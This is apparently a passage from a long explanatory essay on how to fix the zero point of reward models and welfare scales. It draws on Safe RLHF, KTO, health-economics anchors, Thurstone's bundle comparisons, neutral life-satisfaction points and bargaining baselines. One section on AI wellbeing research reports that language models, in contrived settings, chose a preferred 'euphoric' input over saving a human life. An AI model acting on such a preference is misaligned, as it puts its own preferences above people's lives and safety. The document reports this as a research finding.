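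Most of the gain in reliability probably comes from the stricter threshold, which a developer could also apply to a single batch of 32. The researchers set the outside option's score to 0 themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can recover a zero that exists in the data, but not whether real annotators refuse responses consistently enough to provide one.

### Safe and unsafe labels

A developer can also have annotators judge each response on its own. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to predict which response people find more helpful and another, the cost model, to predict which they find more harmful. Annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy.

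For a pair in which the first response is the more harmful, the cost model's penalty is

−log σ(C1 − C2) − log σ(s1 × C1) − log σ(s2 × C2)

where C1 and C2 are the two costs, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. An offset doesn't affect the first term, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty, but it changes the other two. A harmless response with a cost of −2 has a label penalty of 0.13. Adding 3 moves its cost to 1 and the penalty to 1.31.

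Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Nobody has to write that response, because each label records which side of the boundary a real response falls on. Going by the labels alone, annotators are as likely to call a response with a cost of 0 harmful as harmless, and 88% would call a response with a cost of 2 harmful.

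The zero matters because training uses it as a limit. The developers would like every response to have a cost of at most 0, but they limit only the average cost, with an adjustable safety margin. Without the margin, a policy could meet the limit with a quarter of its responses at a cost of 3 and the rest at −1, even though annotators would call 95% of the responses at 3 harmful. During training, the weight on cost grows while the average is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. If the labels didn't fix the zero, adding 1 to every cost would make the algorithm sacrifice helpfulness for no reason. Dai and colleagues note that without the labels, and so without updates to the weight, their method reduces to a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost, where an added constant would be harmless.

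They tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and judged them all worse than the adjustable one. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses to their test prompts that human labelers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That figure doesn't depend on the cost model's zero, so it is good evidence that the zero was at least useful. But the zero is somewhat imprecise. Annotators agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time, and after the first round the cost model predicted the labels with about 85% accuracy.

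Later methods keep this zero or a threshold near it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a response as safe if and only if its cost is at most 0. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the limit as a predefined number d. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model is writing, without retraining it. It also describes successors that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. Its summary of the original method mentions only preference labels about harm. A developer who trained a cost model on those labels alone would have no evidence about where to put the threshold.

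This zero concerns harm, so it doesn't show whether a response is worth having. A refusal to answer a harmless question has a negative cost but may be useless. The helpfulness reward in *Safe RLHF* comes from comparisons alone, so its zero is still arbitrary.

### A zero inside the policy

Some training methods use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response but don't take their zero from those labels. *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO scores a response by the policy's implied reward for it, with β set to 1. The reference point is the average of this score over the policy's own responses, which equals the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the scores of desirable responses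 above that average and the scores of undesirable ones below it.

In the running example, the average score under A's best policy is 0.57, so only y3, at 0.93, counts as a gain. Under B's best policy the average is 0.21, so y2, at 0.04, counts as a loss, even if B's members are delighted with it. Offsets don't change these figures. Zero in KTO marks how far training has moved the model's typical response, not whether a person is better off.

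Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the reference point stays fixed, adding an offset to the rewards changes how much value people get from the responses, so preferences alone can't identify those values.

In practice, their algorithm estimates one reference point for all the examples in a small batch. It pairs prompts with responses to other prompts in the batch, averages the scores and replaces a negative average with zero. Removing the reference point lowered accuracy by 4 points on school mathematics problems and 3.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same reference point to train models that write code.

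Labels can contain the missing information about levels, but only if people judged each response separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues made the labels in most of their experiments from comparisons, treating each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. If both responses were terrible, the better one was still labeled desirable.

### Ratings alongside comparisons

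Ratings record a level directly, and comparisons reveal small differences that a five-point scale misses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The strength of preference correlated closely with the difference in helpfulness ratings (0.90). When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

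The form also offered the option "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that choosing a winner would be pointless. This is close to an outside option, but the team excluded those judgments from the data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, can also vote that both answers are bad. Counting that vote as a tie discards the information that both were bad.

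The best reward model in the study learned from the two kinds of data in sequence. The team first trained it to predict helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, then continued with a form of Bradley–Terry training that gives stronger preferences more weight. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 without the first stage. A further adjustment raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024.

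After the first stage, zero meant the lowest helpfulness rating. Nothing in the second stage held it there, and a RewardBench score can't show whether it moved. A developer who wants to keep the rating scale could continue to penalize mispredicted ratings in the second stage, just as *Safe RLHF* keeps safety labels in its cost model's training.

A rating may also depend on what else the rater sees. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate pairs of responses in 47 language varieties and tested whether eight language models could predict the ratings. All eight did better when they saw both responses than when they saw one at a time, by 6 to 12 points on a measure of how well they reproduced the five grades. Detailed grading instructions also helped, particularly for responses seen alone, so even a model giving an absolute grade benefits from something to compare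 with. The human raters also saw both responses, so they might give a mediocre answer a 4 beside a poor one and a 3 beside an excellent one.

### Dead equals zero

Psychologists and health economists worked on this problem well before developers of language models did. Böckenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, proposes three methods for finding the origin of a scale built from comparisons. The methods test statistical models against more general versions of those models.

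Health economists need a zero because they compare treatments that extend life with treatments that improve it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In many studies, people choose between descriptions of health states, and researchers fit a model much like Bradley–Terry to the choices. The results have no natural zero, so researchers need further data to place death on the scale.

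Including death as one of the alternatives works like offering "none of these", but it fails for people who would always choose life. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) analysed interviews with 282 people in England aged 65 and over. About 26% judged at least one of the 16 states they saw to be not worth living in, while at least 14% volunteered that life is always worth living. For someone in the second group, the probability of choosing life is exactly 1. The logistic function approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite reward difference fits, and death would need a value of minus infinity.

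A model fitted to everyone averages over people who sometimes reject a state and people who never do. Flynn and colleagues resampled their respondents to vary the share who ever rejected a state, while holding the states' relative values fixed. This changed the sign of the worst state's estimated value.

| Share who consider some state worse than death | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.260 |
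| 25% | 0.159 |
| 50% | 0.007 |
| 75% | −0.132 |

The same thing could happen with language models. Suppose half of a group would accept any answer over none, while the other half judge each response on its merits and accept a particular response 27% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of −1. Overall, the group accepts it 63% of the time. A model that treats all members as alike gives the response a reward of 0.55, which is above zero and so counts as acceptable, although most of the people who judge responses on their merits would refuse it.

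Flynn and colleagues conclude that only questions that vary both the length and quality of life can reflect everybody's preferences. In *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* (2020), Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues tried two such questions and two others on the same 299 people. The first asked how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life that included 10 years in a given state (time trade-off). The second asked people to choose between states that lasted for different periods. The third asked them to rate states, including death, from 0 to 100, and the fourth asked them to choose between a state and immediate death. Respondents answered once for themselves and once for a 10-year-old child. The table gives the share who valued the worst state above death, for the three methods that reveal each person's answer.

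| Method | For themselves | For a child |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| Rating | 36.8% | 70.2% |
| Choice against death | 23.1% | 32.8% |

Only 23.4% of respondents were consistent across all three methods about whether the worst state was better or worse than death, both for themselves and for the child. The remaining method relies on a statistical model of how people value time, and the worst state for an adult was worth −0.796, −0.468 or −0.227 depending on the model. Ten years in that state would cancel out about eight years in full health under the first estimate, and a little over two under the last.

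Shah and colleagues nevertheless report broad agreement, because every method gave the state a higher value for a child than for an adult. But the methods placed zero differently, so this agreement isn't enough for a welfare formula that depends on the zero. Specialists haven't settled on a method, and *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*, a report on a workshop about health questionnaires for children, records divided opinions. Other researchers combine choices with ratings, much as developers of reward models do. In *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020) placed the choices of 1,450 people in Britain on the scale using their ratings of three states, including being dead.

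The questions about a child resemble the "extended sympathy" that Arrow described, since they ask someone to judge another person's situation. More than half of the respondents had difficulty imagining a 10-year-old's health. The higher values may partly reflect reluctance to shorten a child's life, as Shah and colleagues suggest in discussing an earlier study, rather than a belief that children suffer less in that state. If so, people's feelings about the question have affected the anchor.

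### The same question for different groups

Asking each group the same question gives them zeros defined in the same words, but their levels are comparable only if the situation described leaves the groups equally well off. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* asked members of the general public and people with impaired mobility the same question about death. On average, the public valued the worst state on a mobility questionnaire at 0.171, and people with impaired mobility valued it at 0.242. The difference, about two standard errors, could mean that people adapt to impairment, that the public imagines impairment inaccurately, or that the groups think about death differently.

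With language models, the outside option varies. In *Random Utility with Aggregation*, Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026) study the effect of treating "everything else" as a single alternative. In a survey of breakfast cereals, it might be an omelette for one shopper and pancakes for another. It can also change with the items on offer. A premium cereal on the shelf may indicate a wealthy area, where the other breakfasts are better too. In simulations where the outside option varied like this and shoppers ranked the other breakfasts differently against the cereals, the usual model produced biased values and sometimes reversed the order of two products. Similarly, an annotator who sees two polished answers may expect another attempt to be polished too, and so reject both more readily.

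Comparing fitted values across groups can be misleading even if the values are right for each group. Suppose the original rewards for A and B both measure value relative to having no answer. Maximin then selects y2, where A gets 1 and B gets 1.5. Now suppose A's members gain access to good doctors, which makes going without the system's answer 2 units better for them. Their anchored rewards fall to −2, −1 and 1. A now looks worse off than B under y1 and y2 because its alternative has improved, and maximin switches to y3, A's favourite. High standards have the same effect, because a demanding group refuses more responses. A developer may have good reason to care about how much each group gains from the system, but that is different from how well off each group is.

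Survey researchers partly correct for differences in standards by asking everyone to rate both their own situation and the same short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. Suppose B's members rate y2 at 2 out of 5 and A's members rate it at 3, so B seems worse served. Both groups also rate a vignette about a user whose answer left out an important side effect. If B rates that answer at 1 and A rates it at 4, B places y2 above the vignette and A places it below, so A now seems worse served. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), who developed the method, found such a reversal in surveys of political influence. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents, but the vignette ratings indicated that they had less.

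The correction assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignette as to themselves, and that both groups understand the vignette as describing the same level. The second assumption is hard to defend when the groups want different things. If the vignette described a long, thorough answer, A would see a good outcome and B a bad one. A vignette about a patient who took the wrong dose might work better, because both groups would see the harm in the same way, but a developer would still have to justify that assumption without relying on the preference data.

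### Gaining by refusing

An outside option lets people exaggerate how badly off they are, which they can't do in ordinary comparisons because the data don't contain levels. In the earlier case where both groups' original rewards measure value relative to no answer, maximin selects y2. When A's members answer truthfully, they accept y2 over nothing 73% of the time. If they accept it only 27% of the time, and refuse the other responses correspondingly more often, all of A's learned rewards fall by 2. Maximin then selects y3, which raises A's true reward from 1 to 3 and lowers B's from 1.5 to 0.

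B's members can do the same. If both groups exaggerate by 2, maximin selects y2 again, but its anchored rewards become −1 for A and −0.5 for B. A system that stays silent when a response looks unacceptable would then give no answer, although both groups actually prefer y2 to nothing. The risk of getting no answer gives people some reason to be honest, unless the system always answers.

Using the sum of rewards removes this incentive, because offsets don't affect the choice, but people can still gain by exaggerating the gaps between responses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can gain from such misreporting under existing methods, including those designed for diverse preferences, and that a single strategic annotator can do arbitrarily large damage to total welfare. The paper also proves that, in the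 worst case, any method that makes honesty the best strategy must perform k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of annotators. Its proposed algorithm estimates a reward for each annotator and combines the estimates using medians, which limits the influence of extreme reports. The algorithm is approximately strategyproof, and with enough annotators and data it approaches the best policy, provided the data cover the relevant responses well.

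A developer could set a group's zero in a similar way, at the point where the median member is indifferent between getting an answer and getting none. One person who refused everything would then barely move the zero. But every member gains if the group looks worse off, and if most of them exaggerate, the median moves too.

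## Locating zero from combinations of outcomes

Researchers can name a zero, such as refusing an answer or death, and ask people to judge outcomes against it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone saw that zero could also be found from choices among things people want, as long as some of the choices offer two things together. *The Measurement of Value*, a talk Thurstone gave in 1952, describes an experiment then in progress in which several hundred people chose between possible birthday presents. Some questions asked whether they would rather have both A and B, or only C. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published the method in 1957.

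### Two presents against one

Say the choices produce fitted scores of 2 for present a, 3 for present b and 4.2 for the two together. Each score is a true value, u, plus the same unknown offset, c. The pair is a single option, so its score contains the offset once, while the separate scores of its parts contain it twice. If the value of the pair is the sum of the values of its parts, then

s(a) = u(a) + c

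s(b) = u(b) + c

s(a and b) = u(a) + u(b) + c

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves only the offset:

c = s(a) + s(b) − s(a and b) = 2 + 3 − 4.2 = 0.8

Zero therefore lies at 0.8 on the fitted scale. Measured from there, the presents are worth 1.2 and 2.2, and the pair is worth 3.4. If the developer had added 10 to every score, the formula would give 10.8, which is the same point on the shifted scale. Comparing video clips of different lengths determines the zero of a robot's reward for a similar reason, since a constant added to the reward at every step doesn't cancel when one clip has more steps than the other.

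The pair's score exceeds b's by 1.2, which is the value of a. Asking people to choose between both presents and b alone would measure this gap only in principle, because almost everyone would take both, however little they cared about a. When everyone makes the same choice, no finite reward gap fits the data. Comparing the pair with an unrelated present C avoids this problem, because people have a reason to choose either side.

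The method could distinguish the two versions of B's rewards in the running example. In the original version, y1 is worth 2 to B's members and z2, an answer to a different prompt, is worth 1, so a package of both is worth 3, which is 1 more than y1 alone. With 3 added to every single answer's reward, y1 is worth 5 and z2 is worth 4, so the package is worth 9, which is 4 more than y1 alone. The difference between any two single answers is the same in both versions, so only comparisons that include the package can distinguish them.

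### When the parts overlap

This method depends on the values of the outcomes being additive. If the pair is worth k more than the sum of its parts, the formula puts zero at c − k instead of c. A record player and a record are complements, so k is positive, the estimated zero is too low, and everything looks better than it is. Two desk lamps are substitutes, so k is negative and the estimated zero is too high. For example, if overlap between a and b reduces their combined value by 0.5, the pair scores 3.7 instead of 4.2. The formula then puts zero at 1.3 instead of 0.8, and a seems to be worth 0.7 instead of 1.2.

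Two answers to one question are an extreme case. A person who already has the better answer may gain nothing from the other. If so, the pair scores the same as the better answer alone, and the formula returns the score of the worse one. For group A, pairing y2 with y3 puts zero at 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, which makes y1 look worse than no answer. Pairing y1 with y3 puts zero at 0 instead. To avoid this, a developer would have to bundle answers to unrelated requests, and even then the second answer might be worth less because the reader is tired.

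With several presents, an experimenter can partly check the assumption. Five presents make ten pairs, each pair gives its own estimate of zero, and widely scattered estimates would show that some of the presents interact. But the estimates can agree even when the assumption is false. If people mostly enjoy getting a present at all, every additional one might be worth 0.5 less than it would be by itself. All ten estimates would then be 0.5 too high, and bundles of three would give the same wrong answer. The method finds the point at which adding something to a bundle makes no difference, which may not be the point at which having it is no better than having nothing.

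Thurstone thought diminishing returns would probably go unnoticed among four or five different objects. Gulliksen (1955), in *Measurement of Subjective Values*, tested this with foods. He used four laws to predict the value of a combination of foods from the values of its parts. One was simple addition, and the others used a square root, a logarithm and a negative exponential. The negative exponential, a law of diminishing returns, fitted best, but not markedly better than the others.

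This result is mixed for locating zero, because addition did about as well as the alternatives, but they can put zero somewhere else. The table applies three simple assumptions to the same scores of 2, 3 and 4.2. In the second, values level off towards a ceiling 10 units above zero, and each present covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

| Assumption | Position of zero | Value of a | Value of b |
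|---|---|---|---|
| Values add | 0.80 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Values level off towards a ceiling | 0.37 | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| Squares of values add | −1.50 | 3.50 | 4.50 |

A present with a score of 0.5 would be worse than nothing under the first assumption and better than nothing under the other two. Each assumption fits these three scores exactly. Scoring more bundles would help distinguish them, but Gulliksen's result suggests that assumptions can fit almost equally well even when they place zero at clearly different points.

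### What could count as adding well-being

Thurstone's method treats value as physicists treat length. Two rods laid end to end make a longer rod, and its length is the sum of the two. Measurement theorists call this extensive measurement, and they have worked out when it is possible. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, states five conditions on a set of objects, a way of joining them and a ranking:

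- The ranking is transitive.
- It leaves no two objects unranked.
- Grouping doesn't matter, so joining a to the combination of b and c gives the same result as joining the combination of a and b to c.
- If a ranks at least as high as b, it still does after the same object is joined to both, and the reverse also holds (independence).
- No object is infinitely better than another (the Archimedean condition).

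If all five hold, we can assign the objects numbers that rank them correctly and add up when the objects are joined. Only the unit of these numbers is arbitrary, so their zero is fixed. Any object that makes no difference when joined to another must have the value zero, because adding any other number would change the sum.

Substitutes violate independence. Someone may prefer a lamp to a pen, yet prefer a pen and a lamp to two lamps.

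Nebel asks whether different people's well-being can be added together. Addition requires a natural way of joining lives or parts of lives, and naming some level "zero" isn't enough. Celsius sets zero at the freezing point of water, so the sum of two Celsius readings is a sum of differences from freezing, but two objects at 2 °C don't in any sense have a combined temperature of 4 °C.

One possible way to combine outcomes is to join stretches of experience within a life, which extends Skyrms and Narens's approach to pleasure. A stretch has zero value if adding it makes the life neither better nor worse. But independence then requires that the order of events not matter, and many people think a life that improves is better than one that declines through the same stages in reverse. Years of hard training to become an astronaut may also be worth more if the person later goes into space. The Archimedean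 condition has the odd consequence that for any life, however wonderful, a long enough series of barely worthwhile moments would be better.

Joining whole lives avoids adding up moments. The obvious way to join them is to imagine people living side by side, but it is unclear what quantity should then increase with the size of the population. If it is the goodness of the population, independence rules out caring about equality, since adding the same third group to two populations can create inequality in one and not in the other. If it is how good the lives are for the people living them, population size shouldn't matter so much. When every life in one population is better than every life in another, the first seems better for its members even if the second is far larger, yet the second would have the higher sum if it were large enough. Saying that populations contain amounts of well-being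 comes close to assuming what Nebel wants to establish.

One could instead join lives end to end, as if the same person lived Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's, with no memory of the first during the second. The total would then belong to one person, but this method depends on whether a person could survive such a change. It also implies that anyone with a good life should want to live it again and again.

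Nebel's last proposal combines facts that are good or bad for a person. If it is good in itself that a life improves over time, that improvement counts as a separate fact, so the order of events no longer causes a problem for the sum. To add several people's goods, however, we need to match each good with an equally good fact, and all these facts must be able to be true of one person without their combination creating any further good or harm. Nebel calls this a very strong assumption and ends up unsure whether a sum of well-being exists.

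A developer with two groups, A and B, faces the population version of the problem. Members of each group can judge a package of two answers for themselves. But no member of either group receives the combination "y3 for A and y3 for B". Judgments of packages can therefore locate a zero for each group, while saying that the groups are equally well off at their zeros requires a further assumption.

### A zero in language models' own preferences

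In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a zero in the preferences that language models express about their own conversations, which are separate from the rewards that a reward model learns from people. They report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. They call what they measure functional wellbeing and take no position on whether the models are conscious.

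*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed pairs of transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They did the same with images and audio clips, and tested 56 models. They then fitted a descendant of Thurstone's model, which gives each experience an average utility and a standard deviation. For twelve models with public weights, the fitted utilities predicted 84.6% of choices. Linear formulas applied to the models' internal activity predicted 82.9%, so the preferences were not only a feature of the final text.

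Predicting choices well doesn't locate a zero, for the reasons that apply to any reward model. Ren and colleagues also asked models to compare bundles of options, and Williams takes the results as a sign that the sizes of the utility gaps are meaningful, not only their order. Locating an additive zero also requires assuming that a second experience is worth as much in a bundle as it would be alone. Gulliksen's results for foods neither clearly confirmed that assumption nor ruled it out.

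The table gives some of the values that the Center for AI Safety reports.

| Type of conversation | Utility |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| Attempted jailbreak | −1.63 |

A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. Moving zero would not change the gap of 3.93 between the top and bottom rows, but it could change the signs of rows near the middle. Ten of the 18 types of conversation in the full list are negative, and moving zero down by 0.4 would make five of those ten positive.

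The AI Wellbeing Index, a ranking of models that accompanies the study, relies more heavily on the zero. It reports the share of a model's experiences that are not "confidently negative". By this measure, larger models are consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same developer. Grok 4.20 scored highest of the leading models tested and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*. Each model has its own zero, so an error in the zero that varied with model size would look like a difference in happiness. Noise could also make smaller models look happier. Their preferences are less coherent, and if this makes their utilities less certain, fewer of their experiences will count as confidently negative, even if just as many are bad.

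### Self-reports and the stop button

In one check of the utilities against other behaviour, Ren and colleagues showed a model a single transcript and asked it to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy the transcript had made it feel. Across 42 models, the correlation between these ratings and the utilities averaged 0.47, and it was higher in more capable models.

This correlation is moderate evidence that the two measures share a cause, but it is no evidence about where zero lies, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the correlation unchanged. A model could rate every conversation at 5 or above, and its ratings could still correlate perfectly with the utilities even if half the utilities are negative. The rating scale has a neutral point at 4, which means "neither happy nor unhappy", so a direct test of the zero would be whether models rate experiences with a utility of 0 at 4.

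In a second check, the researchers told models that they could call a function named end_conversation at any time. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with lower predicted utility. An exit resembles the outside option of choosing none of the responses, and it could in principle supply a zero, at the utility where a model is indifferent between continuing and stopping. But this negative correlation doesn't show that models start leaving at zero.

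Williams thinks this experiment comes closer than related work to testing for something like pleasure and pain, but has several reservations. The correlation was much stronger in some models than in others, though this isn't decisive, because a model, like a person, might have reasons to continue a conversation it dislikes. The correlation also has a less interesting explanation. Training teaches models which requests are inappropriate, and judging a request inappropriate could lead a model both to end the conversation and to report that it was a sad one. Ren and colleagues didn't change the internal activity linked to utility while keeping the conversation fixed, which would have helped to separate these explanations. They also didn't test whether models act to prolong or repeat the experiences they rate highly.

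Williams's larger worry is that the evidence may concern preferences rather than felt states. A person can want one thing more than another without finding either pleasant, and a chess player can judge that a game is going badly without minding. The question put to the models also presupposes that they can be happy or sad, which might prompt them to play a character who can. If so, the zero would belong to that character. Williams concludes that the existing studies neither establish nor rule out states that function like pleasure and pain.

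Ren and colleagues have a partial answer. They also created inputs called euphorics, which a model prefers as strongly as possible. Ren told Fortune (2026) that the process optimises only a model's choices between two options. Yet the resulting images also raised models' self-reported happiness, made their open-ended replies more positive and made them less likely to end a conversation. It would be surprising if a mere preference came with all these effects, though a model playing a contented character might behave the same way. The preferences can also be strange. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

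Even researchers who use the same vocabulary have different zeros in mind. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that Ren and colleagues study behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with moral status, whereas Han and colleagues study a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals. For Han and colleagues, zero would presumably mean being neither ahead of nor behind those goals. A model succeeding at a tedious task would be above zero in this sense but below zero in Ren and colleagues' sense.

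### Where people put the neutral point

Researchers who study human well-being have asked about zero more directly. Surveys often have people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, where 0 is only the lowest available answer. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on well-being, notes that comparing ways of improving lives doesn't require a neutral point. Like health economists, researchers do need one to weigh improving lives against extending them.

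*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, converted to the 0–10 scale where necessary.

| What the survey asked about | Neutral point | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The level that is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| The level at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
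| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The level at which being alive is better than being dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
| The minimum acceptable level for living another year | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

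The average estimate is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more, but two questions from one survey account for 88% of the weight in the second figure. Averaging also hides how much the estimates depend on the question. Those from questions about death or a life worth living fell between about 0.5 and 2.5, while the one from the question about satisfaction was just above the middle of the scale. Two of the British estimates come from the same pilot study but differ by 4 points because the questions were different.

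Dupret and Plant illustrate why the neutral point matters with a person who would live another 30 years at a level of 7. If the neutral point is 5, saving that person's life is worth 2 × 30, or 60 units, where a unit is one point for one year. If the neutral point is 2, saving the same life is worth 150 units. The highest and lowest estimates in the table would give about 29 and 193 units.

Dupret and Plant find no number satisfactory as the neutral point. A neutral point of 5 implies that extending the lives of the many people who rate themselves below 5 would be bad. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. Anything in between lacks a theoretical justification. They suggest that the answer depends on what well-being is. If it is happiness, a natural zero is being neither happy nor unhappy, which is 5 on a happiness scale. If it is a person's own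 judgement of their life, people may be entitled to set the zero for themselves. The two views could be compatible if people expect that someone with a life satisfaction of 2 would be neither happy nor unhappy on the whole. Until there is better evidence, they recommend that researchers report how their conclusions change with the neutral point.

### Whether these zeros coincide

A present has zero value if adding it to another present makes no difference. A conversation has zero utility for a language model if it falls between the experiences that count as good and those that count as bad. Many people judge that living is no better than dying at a life satisfaction of about 2. These three zeros need not mark the same level of anything. For example, a person with an excellent life can receive a worthless present.

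Candidates for the zero of a whole life can also fall at different levels. Nebel lists several from the literature, including the value of never existing, the value of a life that never gets better or worse, and the value of a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, whom Nebel cites, argue that a life could be better for the person than not existing and still be below the level at which adding it makes the world neither better nor worse.

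The choice between these zeros can determine which group a developer prioritizes. If packages of answers confirm the original rewards in the running example, y3 is worth 3 to A and nothing to B, so B is worse off in what it gains from the system. But A's members might have an average life satisfaction of 3, and B's an average of 8. If a single answer hardly changes those averages and both groups use the scale in the same way, A is worse off by that measure whichever response the developer deploys.

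Nash welfare would then depend on the neutral point, because it weights a small gain for each group by 1 divided by the group's distance above that point. A small gain for A would count about 3 times as much as an equal gain for B if the neutral point is 0.56, 6 times as much if it is 2, and 29 times as much if it is 2.82, the average of the eight estimates. If it is 5.30, A is below the neutral point and the formula no longer applies. Maximin would favour A at all of these estimates.

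## Measuring fairness without an absolute zero

A developer who doesn't know how well off each group is can still measure how much each group gains or loses relative to a baseline response. Subtracting a group's reward for the baseline from its reward for another response to the same prompt removes the offset, but the result depends on which baseline the developer chooses.

### Gains over a baseline policy

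One option is to subtract the reward of a baseline policy, such as the model before preference training. Both policies answer the same prompts, the group's reward model scores all the answers, and the difference between the two average scores is the group's gain.

Suppose the baseline writes y1, y2 and y3 equally often. It is worth 1.33 to A and 1.17 to B, which gives these gains:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
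|---|---|---|---|
| A's gain | −1.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |
| B's gain | 0.83 | 0.33 | −1.17 |

These are the centred rewards from earlier, so centring is the same as measuring gains over a policy that picks at random from the list. The largest minimum gain is −0.33, for y2. If the baseline always writes y1, A's gains are 0, 1 and 3 and B's are 0, −0.5 and −2. The largest minimum gain is then 0, for y1, because any other response makes B worse off than under the baseline. In general, if no policy is better than the baseline for every group, the baseline has the largest minimum gain.

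Nash bargaining maximises the product of the groups' gains, and considers only policies under which nobody loses. The baseline is then called the disagreement point, because it represents what the parties get if they fail to agree. With the uniform baseline, every single response leaves one group worse off, so the policy has to randomise. If it produces y3 with probability q and y2 otherwise, the product is

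(2q − 1/3) × (1/3 − 1.5q)

Both gains are positive when q is between 1/6 and 2/9, and their product is highest at q = 7/36, or about 19%. At that q, A gains 1/18 and B gains 1/24. Doubling B's rewards would double B's gain from every policy but leave the best q unchanged, so the best q doesn't depend on the units of the rewards, just as it doesn't depend on their offsets.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this solution with two others. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes each party's gain the same fraction of the most it could have gained. All three give y3 a probability of 19% or 20% here. The baseline matters much more:

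| How often the baseline writes y1, y2 and y3 | Single response with the largest minimum gain | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | y2 | 81% y2, 19% y3 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | y2 | 55% y1, 45% y2 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | y3 | 24% y2, 76% y3 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | y1 | y1 |

If the baseline favours a group, the bargain does too. This makes sense when the parties would fall back on the baseline if they failed to agree. In a standard model where two people take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient, and a person with a good fallback can hold out for more.

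However, groups of annotators don't make each other offers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where they treat the moral theories a person finds plausible as parties to a bargain. They point out that the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. They suggest several disagreement points, including the worst available result for each party, a lottery in which a randomly chosen party gets its favourite option, and doing nothing. In the running example, using the worst results gives y3 a probability of 25%, and using the lottery gives it 29%.

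The developer must also decide whether the groups bargain over each prompt separately or over all prompts together. Suppose the baseline chooses at random between two responses to each of two prompts. On the first prompt, A's favourite is worth 10 more to A than the alternative and 1 less to B. On the second, the groups' positions are reversed. Neither group can gain on one prompt without the other losing, so separate bargains change nothing. In a joint bargain, each group gets its favourite response on the prompt it cares more about, and each gains 4.5 over the two prompts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem for the Nash approach that the outcome depends on how decisions are grouped, because nobody can bargain over all of life's decisions at once. The problem is smaller for a developer, since training already averages over many prompts.

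### Whether the pretrained model is a fair starting point

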